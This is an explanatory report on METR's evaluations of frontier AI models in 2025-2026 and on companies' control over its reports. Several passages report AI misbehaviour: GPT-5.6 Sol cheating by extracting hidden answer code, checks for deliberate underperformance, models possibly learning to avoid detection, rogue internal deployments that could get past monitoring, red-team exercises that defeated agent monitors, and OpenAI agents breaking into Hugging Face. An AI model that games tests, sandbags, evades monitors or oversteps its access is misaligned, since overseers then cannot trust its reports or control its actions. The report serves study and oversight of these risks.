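By November 2026 METR was testing much stronger models on harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that these models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization, and were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Some of those tasks required the kind of judgement that research requires. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reported that METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are consistent only if a design could clear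 the bar without being useful to METR.

One likely reason for the weakness is that developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to teach models to choose a research direction, because success is ill-defined and may take months to confirm. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### What companies see in their own work

AI companies can observe agents working on real research tasks, and OpenAI began publishing its observations in September 2026. The first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as its measures of agent activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

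A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

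Three days later the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that such figures contradict forecasts drawn from METR's chart. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate the 80% time horizons that METR's method would give. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon he derived from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one he derived from Google's. For the best models on 1 September he estimated 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes for agents inside OpenAI and nine minutes for those inside Google.

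The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation and is probably too high. By the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, the 50% horizon of 27 hours that METR reported in November implies an 80% horizon of a little over five hours. Using that estimate makes Naam's largest ratio much smaller, but the horizon is still more than 25 times as long as 12 minutes.

The size of the gap also depends on the chosen success rate. The lower two rows of this table come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two rates for each month, with each range of task lengths placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

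| Inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to only two points is weak evidence, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Even so, they are close to Naam's 12 minutes and support his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon, by contrast, doubled about every five months, and METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times as long.

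Naam takes the slow growth at 80% as a sign that agents are unreliable at real work. One reply he addresses is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Benchmark tasks normally have a solution, but a researcher may ask for an analysis of data that do not exist, or for a fix to something that isn't the cause of the fault. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. We would need to know why agents failed at the short tasks to tell whether unreliability or impossible tasks explain the slow growth.

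The tasks also change over time. OpenAI's September report noted that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. A two-hour task from October may be harder for an agent than one from March. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may do the work themselves when they expect agents to fail, which would make the success rates too high. METR's second experiment with developers had the same problem.

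An agent can also be useful without finishing a task alone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A measure of unaided success would count those tasks as failures. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using, since some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

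Naam also answers the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, though he had little Anthropic data to test it with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

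## Testing AI companies' models, before release and inside the companies

METR can measure a model's time horizon without a company's help once the model is on sale. But METR needs the company's permission to test a model before release or to find out how the company uses AI in its own research. Companies have granted more of this access since 2024, but they have kept some control over what METR may publish.

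### Short tests before release

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations including joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on GPT-4o, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Reports on o1 and a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in January 2025, and one on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April. METR complained of short deadlines and limited information.

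Other evaluators had the same problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies typically give outsiders days instead of weeks to test a model. Evaluators can usually question the model but not examine its internal workings, and they often cannot verify what the company tells them about it.

Rushing an evaluation makes it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. An agent may fail a task because the model is not capable enough, but also because a tool breaks, the instructions are ambiguous or the computing budget runs out. An evaluator with no time to tell these failures apart will underestimate the model. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own agent software, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. The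 two sets of tasks were not identical, but the choice of software clearly made a large difference.

METR needs no permission to test a model whose weights are public. In March 2025, it evaluated DeepSeek-R1 without the involvement of the model's developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testing this way avoids any dispute over who approves the report, but METR can start only after the model is released, and it learns nothing about how the developer uses its models internally.

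### GPT-5: from a time horizon to a judgement about risk

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's abilities and also assessed whether GPT-5, or slightly better models, could lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

METR concentrated on two routes to that outcome. The first is AI making AI researchers more than ten times as productive, or otherwise causing a very rapid rise in capability. The second is rogue replication, which closely resembles the autonomous replication that METR tested for in 2023. METR also considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work at OpenAI.

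METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, far below what it thought either route would require. It concluded that further development was very unlikely to reach those levels, as long as the next improvement was no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 and nothing important changed in how the models worked or what they could access.

Three months later, METR applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in a report that explains the steps more fully. METR projected the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, adding 60 days in case the company already had equally capable models internally. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other ways of doing the calculation, METR used 20 hours as its upper bound.

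METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon would probably not bring a tenfold speed-up. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. Researchers who still had to check everything would therefore work less than ten times as fast, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. Rogue replication would require agents to work reliably while evading the police and fraud investigators. Agents at the time could solve hour-long programming problems but could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

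METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours. At about the date METR had chosen for the projection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This did not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, but it showed that the margin was thin.

A low score is also misleading if the model failed on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. METR also examined the reasoning in 81 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged seven as possible underperformance, but human reviewers judged all seven false alarms. The same monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. METR still called its evidence weak, because models could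 probably recognise that they were taking a METR test.

METR used what it called an assurance checklist to ask OpenAI about things METR could not observe. OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in its results. In the answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR published in summary, OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR did not verify these answers, so its conclusion depended on OpenAI's honesty as well as on the trend continuing.

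METR also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later.

### Cheating and harder questions in 2026

By June 2026, METR could no longer base its conclusions on the time horizon. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

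METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A test before release cannot settle whether models have improved or are hiding their misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

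METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model faster. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The same month, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

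### Danger before release

METR had already argued in January 2025, in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing models just before release was not an adequate way to manage their risks. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. During that time, someone could steal the model's weights, employees could misuse the model, or it could do harm while working on the company's own systems. If the model speeds up research, it may also help build a more dangerous successor before anyone outside the company has tested it.

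METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined these dangers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies' internal use as a whole, on a schedule independent of product releases.

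METR wanted to know whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. It borrowed the framework of means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigations. Means are the harmful actions that agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards.

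METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. This finding is not evidence that any agent had started one. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities.

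### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

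The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its models' scores a poor guide to its progress.

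METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. This finding concerns well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on those matches progress in real work. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

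METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Still, Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

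*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out steady progress with a single jump, at Claude Mythos. The public models alone could be read that way. Mowshowitz was surprised that others, including METR's own staff, were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The staff's surprise counts against the suspicion that METR found what it was looking for.

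Outsiders cannot check most of the case, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR reported that the company's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

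### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR thought its methods at the time would not have held up against a company trying to game the review.

Later reviews were more critical. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions, and METR's studies had shown that people estimate their gains from AI poorly.

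The dispute over the August report was about how close the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

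Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, said that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. In its summary in the same document, METR cautioned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

The words "attributable to AI" matter here. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 rather than two, though two is well within METR's range of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless took the November assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

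Anthropic conceded part of the point on 10 November. It said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast the same day. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) had put the chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In the November update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast depends on that speed-up continuing and extending beyond well-specified tasks, and METR's published evidence doesn't settle whether either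 will happen.

### Who controls what METR can say

METR takes no payment for these assessments, but companies decide whether METR gets access, and most of its agreements have given them some power over the published text.

| Assessment | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model for about two weeks, some of its reasoning, and written assurances | OpenAI had to approve the report |
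| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Companies could redact their information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model for ten business days | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text |
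| Acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

In its reports on OpenAI's models, METR said it had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

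The Frontier Risk Report has a more serious weakness. A company that disliked the private findings about it could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, without the public learning why. All four companies stayed, but if a future report had the same rule, readers could not tell whether a missing company had never joined or had left after seeing bad results.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. METR had already addressed such concerns, saying that it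 stood by its conclusions, considered the exercise a major step forward, and wanted clearer disclosure standards in future.

METR also depends on the companies for free use of their models. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and that a colleague with no such conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

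Critics of the redactions have suggested different remedies. Mowshowitz accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, but backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR has proposed a voluntary arrangement in which companies would share evidence about their models' alignment, the controls on their internal agents, and the acceleration of research. Unlike a subpoena, this arrangement could not compel a company that refused to cooperate.

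### Work for governments

METR has contributed to government policy mainly through technical advice. It belongs to a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running large-scale evaluations, according to METR (2026).

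METR has also answered US government consultations since 2023. In 2024 it asked the US AI Safety Institute for fuller guidance on elicitation and making safeguards robust. A month later it suggested security and testing provisions for a proposed rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department. In March 2025 it sent the White House its priorities for the national AI Action Plan.

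In September 2026, METR's advice reached a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI. That July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

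In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. His written testimony covered the Hugging Face break-in, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.
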